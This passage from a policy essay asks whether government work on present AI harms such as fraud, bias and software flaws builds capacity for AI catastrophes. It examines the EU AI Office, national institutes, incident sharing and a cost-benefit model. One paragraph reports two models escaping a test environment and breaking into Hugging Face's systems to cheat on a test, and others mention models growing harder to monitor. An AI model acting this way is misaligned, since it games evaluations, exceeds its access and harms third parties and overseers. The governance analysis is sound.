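Cooperation of this kind does not depend on transfer. Both sides might support algorithm audits, one to catch discrimination and the other to catch dangerous capabilities, even if the auditors learned nothing they could use in a catastrophe. Stix and Maas come closer to the transfer claim when they write that existing rules often provide "the second-best tools" for meeting a new AI problem quickly. They think using these tools is often better than waiting for new ones.

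### General resilience or special powers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should concentrate on resilience. Like Wildavsky, they doubt that anyone can identify most dangers in advance. They consider the risk of catastrophe from an AI system with the wrong goals speculative, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. In their view, organisations will not let a system make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones.

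Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals would help whether or not they are right about this, including more technical experts in government, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty on companies to report harmful events. But they also favour competition between AI companies, open release of models and having several regulators instead of one, which they concede could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Some ways of managing present harms could therefore leave a government less able to handle a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor would go ahead cautiously and prepare to change course if AI does not develop as they expect.

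*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, suggests that a government's action is more extraordinary the more it relies on predicted harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. It argues that keeping powerful AI out of most people's hands would gain a few months at most, because freely available models are only months behind the best ones. General resilience may be the best preparation in principle, but the paper acknowledges that the US government has done little to build it. Doing so requires legislation, funding and coordination among many agencies.

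Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives the opposing view. Coordination in the international systems for nuclear accidents and epidemics developed through decades of practice. Mengesha thinks learning this way may be undesirable or impossible for severe AI risks, because the harm could be greater and there would be less time to respond. Mengesha instead proposes that AI companies, cloud providers, operators of power grids and similar services, and government agencies each file a plan in advance, stating what they would do in a given scenario, what would trigger the action and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and hold drills.

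Mengesha bases part of the argument on experiments in which a group has to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Contributions collapse when players are unsure how much is enough, even among people who would prefer to cooperate. Knowing what others intend to do might prevent this. But nobody has yet set up a registry of these intentions, and the record of pandemic plans during COVID-19 suggests that written plans poorly predict how people will perform. Still, as Mengesha's proposal suggests, people can get practice from drills as well as from real but minor harms.

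In an emergency, governments may not have time to choose between these approaches. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) observes that when something unexpected happens, governments often fall back on existing institutions and legal texts because this is quicker than creating new ones. Institutions are also hard to change once established. An agency designed mainly for present harms could therefore end up handling a catastrophe whether or not it is suited to the task.

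### The EU's AI Office

The European Union has given a regulator unusually strong powers over advanced AI. Since August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on companies that make general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The office can also demand documents and order a company to correct faults, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported in August.

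These powers could be useful in a severe case, but few people are available to use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible had 36 staff in July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of about 40 staff in the AI Office's safety unit by late September. METR took 11 weeks to assess the pace of research at a single company, even with the company's cooperation.

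In July, just before the powers took effect, two OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test they were taking. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post. It was also unclear whether the Act applied, since it generally exempts testing before a model's release.

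The gap resembles the one that Wisconsin's biosafety committee faced in 2011, when the larger question about altered bird flu fell outside its remit. In 2023, Sætra and Danaher noticed a related weakness in the draft AI Act. Its drafters assumed that the seriousness of a system's risk depends on where people use it. That assumption works well for software that selects job applicants, but less well for a model that is dangerous before anyone uses it.

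The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recorded, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow up with the stronger powers, which range from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' claims, because the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. Atmospheric scientists could discover the illegal CFC-11 without relying on anyone's reports,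 but the EU has no comparable way to check on an AI laboratory.

The AI Office is not a good test of whether managing low-stakes risks builds capacity for high-stakes ones, because the Commission gained its powers over the most capable models before national regulators had much practice with ordinary ones. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, which include some police systems, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that other laws already regulate. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would act as their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025.

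The EU does have some older experience to draw on. Commission staff already assess risks to elections and children under the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms and search engines, and they are now responsible for ChatGPT too. Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher whose work Uuk summarises, thinks that a company's documents under one law can inform assessments under the other. But she found that the main remaining gap was institutional, and recommended that the two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments. Unless the teams share what they learn, knowledge gained from present harms will not reach the people responsible for severe ones.

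### National institutes and state laws

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, initially focused on severe risks. It tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and in December 2025 it published a report drawing on evaluations of more than 30 systems, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). In February 2025, the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and announced a team to study the criminal misuse of AI, so capacity built for a large danger is being applied to smaller ones.

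Testing whether an AI model can break into computers is useful for both purposes. The institute's researchers found that a model with explicit instructions and network access could carry out a multi-step attack on an undefended practice network. A police force worried about fraud and an official worried about an attack on the power grid would both want to know this. But the institute began without legal powers to compel a company to hand over a model, so it could excel at recognising severe dangers and still have to ask someone else to stop them. The AI Office has strong powers, but its small staff are still acquiring the technical skills to use them.

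The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has begun work on standards for AI agents, and several states have passed laws aimed directly at preventing catastrophes. NBC 5 Chicago's *New Illinois law aims to prevent AI catastrophes before they happen* reports that large AI companies will have to set safety standards and be more open about them from 1 January 2027. Parts of the Illinois law follow earlier laws in California and New York. California's law, as passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The office has long experience of handling earthquakes and wildfires, but not of judging AI models. That experience might help it organise a response, but is less likely to help it recognise which reports are serious.

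### Who shares incidents and near misses?

In November 2026 the World Internet Conference published an assessment of how prepared 24 countries were for risks from advanced AI. One of its leaders was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2019 argument for connecting the two agendas and now chairs the AI Act's scientific panel. The researchers used public information up to the end of August, without questioning officials, to judge which relatively stable arrangements each country had. They also listed which capacities were relevant to which risks.

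| Capacity | Countries with stable arrangements | Relevant to present harms | Relevant to catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting what AI systems can do once in use | About one-fifth | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About one-quarter | Yes | Not listed |
| Warning other countries and holding joint exercises | Under 30% | Yes | Yes |
| Testing systems by trying to make them fail | Under 40% | Yes | Yes |
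| Responding to incidents and reviewing them afterwards | About 40% | Yes | Not listed |
| Checking companies' claims independently | Over 40% | Yes | Yes |
| Safety research and estimating risks | Nearly half | Not listed | Yes |

The overlap between the last two columns supports the argument that the agendas connect. Four of the five capacities listed for catastrophic risks are also listed for misuse, such as fraud and cyberattacks, or for failures in critical services. But the researchers included only selected capacities, and capacities with the same name can involve different tasks. For example, limiting a customer-service agent's access to a database is much easier than limiting a system that may be trying to get around its restrictions.

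The low figures weaken the case for transfer more than the overlap supports it. About two-thirds of the countries had stable arrangements for setting standards, but only about one-quarter, roughly six countries, had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Airlines needed such systems before they could learn from one another's minor events. Most governments in this group have begun writing rules for AI without a reliable way to find out what is going wrong.

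There are many incidents to learn from. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counted about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in media reports in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. These numbers partly reflect journalists' interest in AI. *AI as Normal Technology* makes the same criticism of another public database, which relies on news reports and so misses anything that does not become news. Near misses inside AI companies are among the events least likely to appear in such databases.

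The assessment could have missed confidential arrangements or counted published ones that nobody uses. Its 24 countries, 13 of them high-income, are not a random sample of the world. But most of the arrangements it did not find probably do not exist, because companies and foreign governments cannot use a reporting system unless they know about it.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

Computer security is a more promising case for the transfer claim, because people have been finding and repairing software flaws for decades. Kapoor and Narayanan use it as a model for resilience in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. After malicious programs began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and became faster at distributing patches. Governments did not restrict access to computers. The change was painful at first, and for a time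 teenagers could bring down major websites. Programs that find flaws on a scale no person could match have been freely available for years, and they have generally helped defenders more than attackers because defenders know their own systems better.

The World Internet Conference reports that recent AI models have become better at finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, although the same skill can help defenders repair them. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that AI might again give attackers the advantage temporarily. They think that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk because many of their systems are poorly defended, and that AI companies' programmes to help defenders are important but not enough.

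Researchers might use AI to find a critical flaw in software that many websites run, then report it privately so that the developers can release a patch within days. If all goes well, this would be near transfer from decades of handling similar flaws. But if details leak early, attackers can use the flaw before website owners install the patch. A large company may have staff who can act overnight, but many schools and small businesses do not, and a website that nobody updates remains vulnerable as long as it runs. Even a successful response would depend mostly on developers and website operators, so it would reveal more about their capacity than about any government's.

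Repairing many flaws at once is harder. A backlog can grow even while defenders improve, because

monthly change in backlog = flaws reported − flaws fixed

Suppose a group of volunteers receives 100 reports of flaws a month and fixes 60, so its backlog grows by 40 a month. If AI triples the reports and helps the volunteers double their capacity to 120 fixes a month, the backlog grows faster, by 180 a month.

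A count of repairs alone therefore cannot show whether defenders are keeping up. Attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, but if that share stays the same while the total doubles, they exploit twice as many. Maintainers who fall behind may also use up time and goodwill they would need in a worse emergency, as the United States used up stockpiled masks in 2009.

Finding flaws is still worthwhile if attackers would otherwise find them first, and a backlog shrinks for good when people repair software faster than AI finds new faults in it. Governments could help by paying for repairs as well as discovery. But ordinary software doesn't stop defenders from replacing faulty code, so repairing it gives them no practice with an AI system that resists correction, which is the danger Yudkowsky and Soares worry about.

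### Does one danger draw attention from the other?

Critics of the 2023 extinction statement argued that concern about distant catastrophes diverts limited money and attention from people whom AI is harming now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read different news headlines about AI. Some headlines warned of catastrophe, while others described present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

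Random assignment makes this strong evidence against a simple form of the complaint, at least for short-term effects on public opinion. But the transfer claim depends on the reverse effect, whether working on present harms takes attention away from catastrophic ones. The experiment also measures worry, and a person can worry about two risks more easily than an official can work on both. Sætra and Danaher point out that companies routinely manage both kinds of risk. A chemical company can guard against spills while planning for the failure of its whole business model. That is true of a company with enough staff for both tasks, but it is less clear for an AI safety unit of about 40 people.

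There is less evidence about what governments do. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, studied 35 speeches and statements by ten African governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies. When these governments discussed safety, they focused overwhelmingly on present problems such as disinformation, privacy and bias. They said little about the concentration of power or the dangers of more capable systems, which Iluobe and Selvan think no country can manage through its own laws alone.

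Concern about disinformation may have diverted the governments' attention from catastrophe, but the documents cannot show that the governments would otherwise have said more about catastrophic risks. Most of them gave more weight to economic development than to either kind of safety, though Morocco was an exception. Iluobe and Selvan also think the two kinds of work can support each other, because disinformation weakens the democratic oversight a country would need against larger dangers.

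The AI Office could provide a better test over the next few years. Its staff will have to enforce deepfake-labelling rules while dealing with incidents such as the one at Hugging Face. If the Commission published how many hours staff spent on each, researchers could see whether work on severe risks fell when labelling cases arrived, or whether the new cases brought in more staff and money for both.

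## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The EU's AI Office has too short a record to settle the transfer claim, so judging it now means comparing what happened in the eight cases.

| Case | Smaller risk | Larger risk | What carried over | What did not | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety | Minor injuries and near misses | Deaths and refinery explosions | Knowledge of the same kind of hazard | BP's success with slips and falls | Good on whether minor events predict deaths, poor on learning |
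| Airlines | Incidents and near misses | Fatal crashes | Lessons about dangers already known to kill | Warnings about helicopters near Reagan National | Fairly good, since researchers compared each airline with its own past |
| Floods, droughts and Fukushima | Earlier floods and droughts, and the 2007 earthquake | Later floods and droughts, and the 2011 tsunami | Forecasts, drills and TEPCO's emergency building | Protection above the design limit | Moderate, with 45 pairs but no places that escaped the first event |
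| Outbreaks | SARS and MERS | COVID-19 | Quick approval of tests, contact tracing and joint command | Fever checks | Moderate, with many countries but few that had practised |
| Treaties | Ozone loss, which was easier to stop but not minor | Climate change | Expert panels, a fund and import licences, reused for HFCs | Deep cuts in carbon dioxide | Only a few treaties, but one prediction made in advance |
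| Biotechnology | Recombinant DNA | Altered pathogens and mirror life | The habit of pausing, and knowledge of how containment fails | A way to decide which dangerous experiments are worth doing | Weak, mostly documents and scientists' statements |
| Staged release of AI | Faults such as flattery | AI systems that nobody can correct | Tests for known faults, and cautious internal use | Unknown, because no such system exists yet | Fair for small faults, none for the larger risk |
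| AI laws and agencies | Fraud, bias and software flaws | An AI catastrophe | Possibly skill at testing systems and repairing flaws | Unknown, though few countries share near misses | Very weak, because most of the agencies are new |

In every case where the larger event has happened, some but not all of the capacity carried over. The evidence gets worse as the stakes rise. It is best for mines and airliners, where a single accident kills between one person and a few hundred, and worst for mirror life and AI, where people fear a global catastrophe that has not occurred.

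### Conditions for transfer

The most popular explanation for why lessons carry over is that small and large risks share causes. Rock falls in mines, airline near misses of a recognised type and the step from CFCs to HFCs all fit this explanation. The usual evidence that lessons do not carry over is that minor injuries fall while deaths do not, but this is easy to overstate. EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* compares a fall in the US injury rate, from 8.5 to 3.0 per 200,000 working hours between 1993 and 2016, with the 5,190 deaths in 2016, the most in eight years. But the injury figure is a rate, while the death figure is a count, which tends to rise when more people are working.

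Two cases don't fit the pattern, in opposite ways. At Texas City, operators had repeatedly overfilled the tower that later overflowed, yet BP learned little from those incidents. TEPCO built its emergency centre to withstand earthquake shaking and used it to manage a nuclear accident that a tsunami had caused. Experience with a smaller event seems to help prevent a larger one only if people removed a cause that the two share. It may help them respond even if the two share only a consequence, such as a lost power supply or thousands of patients waiting for tests.

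Experience also seems to carry over better when the later event is only modestly larger than the earlier one, judging by the paired floods and droughts. South Korea is the clearest exception. Its 909 new COVID-19 cases on 29 February 2020 were nearly five times as many as in its whole MERS outbreak, yet its rules for approving tests worked well, although its isolation rooms filled up. The size of the jump matters mainly for capacity with a fixed limit, such as rooms, levees and stockpiles, because a rule can apply to a million patients as easily as to a hundred. Reagan National is an exception of the opposite kind, since the FAA failed to prevent a collision there even though a collision differs from a near miss by only a few hundred feet.

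General capacity, meaning capacity not tied to one hazard, did well when the danger changed. The Federal Reserve's lending powers were useful after an attack that nobody had planned for, and government effectiveness predicted COVID-19 deaths better than emergency plans did. The Kigali Amendment is the main exception. It relied on institutions that governments had designed for one family of industrial chemicals, and this narrow design helped because HFCs were similar enough to CFCs for the same institutions to handle them. American performance during COVID-19 also counts against relying on general capacity alone.

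The fourth candidate is that people investigate small events for what they could have become. Airlines do this, and BP mostly did not. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* treats near misses as early warnings that do little harm but help only people who can recognise them. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* found that most of the nurses studied at a Chinese hospital could not tell near misses from hazards or from events that had harmed a patient. When the smaller event has already killed people, as SARS had, governments need less imagination to take it seriously. TEPCO and Reagan National show that investigation is not enough, because the people who recognised the danger could not make their organisations act.

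Time and money matter too. Governments on the Danube had 11 years and a large budget between their two floods, whereas TEPCO had too little time to finish a breakwater. But more time isn't always better, because people forget. In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, Peter Madsen, who later led the airline study, examined fatal accidents in US coal mines from 1983 to 2006. A fatal accident made another at the same mine about 85 per cent less likely over the next two years, according to BYU, Madsen's university. The effect then faded and was gone after about five years. A minor accident made a fatal one 7 per cent less likely, for only a year.

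Madsen put a mine's chance of a fatal accident at roughly 1 in 250 a year. A minor accident lowers that chance to about 1 in 269, and a fatal one lowers it to about 1 in 1,700. The drop after a minor accident supports the weak reading of the transfer claim, but it is small. It also conflicts with Yorio and Moore's finding that mines with more incidents had slightly more deaths the following year. An accident is both a sign that a mine is dangerous and a reason to make it safer, so the result depends on how well a researcher separates the two.

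The improvement in mine safety after a death may not come from learning either. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) found that after a death, inspections and penalties increase and less severe accidents fall by 10 per cent. Mine operators may be responding to the inspectors, and may relax when inspectors come less often.

Madsen suspects that staff turnover explains the forgetting. About 37 per cent of the mining workforce leaves each year, and if everyone were equally likely to leave, only a tenth of the people present at an accident would still be there five years later. A national space research centre had the same weakness. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a case study of the centre, found that staff often kept the lessons of failures in their memories or passed them on in conversation. Singapore, by contrast, still had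 much of what it learned from SARS 17 years later, probably because it had put those lessons into laws, a permanent crisis group and a hospital.

None of the five conditions guarantees transfer. The exceptions suggest a sixth condition, that the people who see the warning can act on it or persuade someone who can. The controllers at Reagan National lacked that authority, as did TEPCO's engineers and the OpenAI testers who felt that the flattering model was slightly off.

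This sixth condition is a hypothesis to test on other cases, because it comes from the same cases it explains. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and eight cases can cover at most eight of them. With so few cases and so many possible explanations, a reader who looked hard enough could find a pattern even if none existed.

### Learning from almost no events

Organisations facing a rare disaster have little experience to learn from. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways to learn more. An organisation can record a rare event in more detail and consider several interpretations of it, as the NTSB did after the Potomac collision. It can also simulate experience by working through events that nearly happened or could have happened, as TEPCO's engineers did in 2008.

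March and colleagues also distinguish between agreeing on an interpretation of history and getting it right. People need some agreement before they can act together, but they can agree and still be wrong, as BP's managers were about injury rates. An organisation that waits for agreement, as TEPCO did, may act too late on a correct calculation, but one that acts on every unusual calculation will waste a lot of money.

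Better interpretation can't remove the statistical limits on learning from small events. Let *M* be the total probability of all the kinds of event that have not yet appeared in the records:

*M* = sum of *p*(*x*) for every kind of event *x* missing from the records

In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) proved that no method can reliably estimate *M* to within a small percentage of its true value without assuming something about how the probabilities are distributed. A method might correctly report that *M* is close to zero without distinguishing one in a thousand from one in a million, and a government would prepare very differently for each. The same limit applies to extreme sizes, such as a flood higher than any on record. Engineers avoid this limit by assuming a shape for the statistical curve, so their answer depends partly on that assumption.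 Weaker assumptions can be enough when the distribution has a "heavy tail", meaning that very large events are relatively common.

This helps explain why it is so difficult to go from managing moderate events to managing unprecedented ones. A town can learn how to run an evacuation from twenty small floods, but it can't work out from those floods alone how likely a flood ten times larger is.

### Why skill can get in the way

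Practice can also make organisations neglect unfamiliar dangers. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, distinguish exploitation, which means using and refining what an organisation already knows, from exploration, the search for new knowledge. Exploitation usually brings quicker and more certain rewards, so an organisation does more of what it is good at, gets even better at it, and gives up more each time it tries something else. Levinthal and March call this the success trap, and BP's bonuses for good injury figures would have strengthened it.

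Skill in one part of an organisation can also reduce the pressure on another part to fix problems, as the controllers' "make it work" attitude may have done at Reagan National. The Chinese hospital nurses also preferred solving the immediate problem to removing its cause. This is sensible when patients are waiting, but large problems may go unfixed because the staff with the most practice are so good at handling the small ones.

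Levinthal and March expect experience to make nuclear safety staff overconfident, because the staff almost never see the event they are trying to prevent. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year. An engineer who works there for 30 years has a 97 per cent chance of never seeing one. At a plant with a tenth of the risk, the chance is 99.7 per cent. Both engineers will probably remember a long and successful career, although the first plant was ten times as likely to have a disaster.

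The same theory gives a reason to expect some transfer. Organisations that already know something about a new field can better judge which developments matter and what to study next. They need that knowledge in advance because building a capability in a hurry costs more, and there may not be time to build it. An AI agency that has tested hundreds of ordinary systems should find it easier to understand an unfamiliar one than an agency that hires its first engineer during an emergency.

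But nobody knows exactly what a future emergency will require. Levinthal and March point out that specialised knowledge brings the quickest benefits, while broader or deeper knowledge makes it easier to adapt to change but is harder to justify in the present. This may be why general capacity is so useful in the cases and so often underfunded. They conclude that organisations should keep trying to learn but expect less from it, which is also a reasonable response to Madsen's 7 per cent.

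### How the choice of cases affects the result

All these patterns depend on which events people chose to study. Investigators examined Texas City, Fukushima and the Potomac collision because they were disasters, and looked back for missed warnings. Singapore and South Korea were widely admired, so researchers looked for good preparation there. Investigators and researchers seldom study refineries with ordinary records or countries with average pandemic outcomes.

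Studying only disasters can badly mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose 800 refineries have good injury records and 200 have poor ones, and over ten years 1 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second explode. The refineries with good records are a third as likely to explode, but because there are four times as many of them, they account for eight of the 14 explosions. Anyone who studied only the explosions would find that most of the refineries had good injury records, and might conclude that such records are worthless or even dangerous.

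Disasters that people prevented are even harder to count. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015), investigators concluded that Southwest's "slam dunk" accident at Burbank probably wouldn't have happened on a longer runway. There, the same flying would have looked like one more successful landing. If an airline had trained its pilots to abandon such approaches, nobody could identify the crash that the training prevented. Because prevented disasters leave no such record, practice on small risks looks less useful than it is.

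Other biases make practice look more useful than it is. Capable institutions tend to manage both small and large risks well, so their small successes can seem to have caused their large ones. Levinthal and March add that organisations promote people who have succeeded and retell their successes without mentioning luck. Much of the testimony about Y2K came from officials who had supported the preparations or worked on them.

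These biases pull in opposite directions, but we have no reason to think they cancel out. The mine records, the airline study and the comparison of countries during COVID-19 also have gaps, but they deserve more weight than the famous stories because they include many ordinary cases.

### Does it transfer, and is it the best way to prepare?

The strong reading of the transfer claim raises the separate question of whether small risks are the best place to focus effort. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows that they might not be, even if capacity does transfer.

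Suppose a government can spend a fixed amount of effort either on a small risk or directly on a large one. Let *B* be the benefit of spending it on the large risk. Spending it on the small risk brings a direct benefit *d*, such as fewer injuries now. It also brings a share *t* of *B* through transfer, but loses a share *c* of *B* through false reassurance. Working on the small risk is better overall if

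*d* + (*t* − *c*)*B* > *B*

which is the same as

*t* − *c* > 1 − *d*/*B*

Capacity transfers, on balance, whenever *t* − *c* is above zero. Whether the small risk is the better use of the effort depends on a different threshold, which changes with *B*. With *d* fixed at 10, the thresholds are:

| Benefit of direct work (*B*) | Net transfer (*t* − *c*) needed for small-risk work to win |
|---|---|
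| 8 | More than −0.25 |
| 10 | More than 0 |
| 20 | More than 0.5 |
| 50 | More than 0.8 |
| 100 | More than 0.9 |

If *B* is 100, small-risk work is the better choice only if its net transfer is above 0.9. A net transfer of 0.3 would be high compared with the eight cases, but it would bring a total benefit of only 40, against 100 for direct work. Spending the money on small risks could therefore be a mistake even if capacity does transfer.

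The answer reverses if little can yet be done about the large risk directly. With *B* at 8, work on the small risk is the better choice even with no transfer, because 10 is more than 8. It would still be better if false reassurance reduced *B* by up to a quarter. In that case, though, the main reason to do the work is its present benefit, not preparation for catastrophe.

Governments can also do some of both. The first direct work on a danger is often the most valuable. Suppose three successive units of direct work would bring benefits of 100, 40 and 12, while a unit of small-risk work brings 10 plus a net transfer of 0.3 times the benefit of the direct unit it replaces. Direct work is better for the first two units, but for the third, small-risk work brings 10 + 0.3 × 12, or 13.6, which is more than the 12 from direct work. A sensible government would fund the obvious direct measures before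 relying on practice with small risks.

*B* is the hardest number to estimate. If direct work lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save about 8,000 of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, in expectation. If it lowered the chance by one in a billion, it would save eight. If the small-risk work saves ten people now, net transfer would have to exceed 0.998 for that work to save more lives than direct work in the first case, but could be slightly negative in the second. Records of small events can't show which estimate is right, so people who agree about how well capacity transfers may still disagree about what to fund.

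The calculation also assumes that the same money could be spent on either purpose, which was not true of corporate spending on Y2K. If the alternative is no work at all, small-risk work is worth paying for as long as its direct benefit, plus any capacity it builds for high-stakes risks, outweighs the harm from false reassurance.
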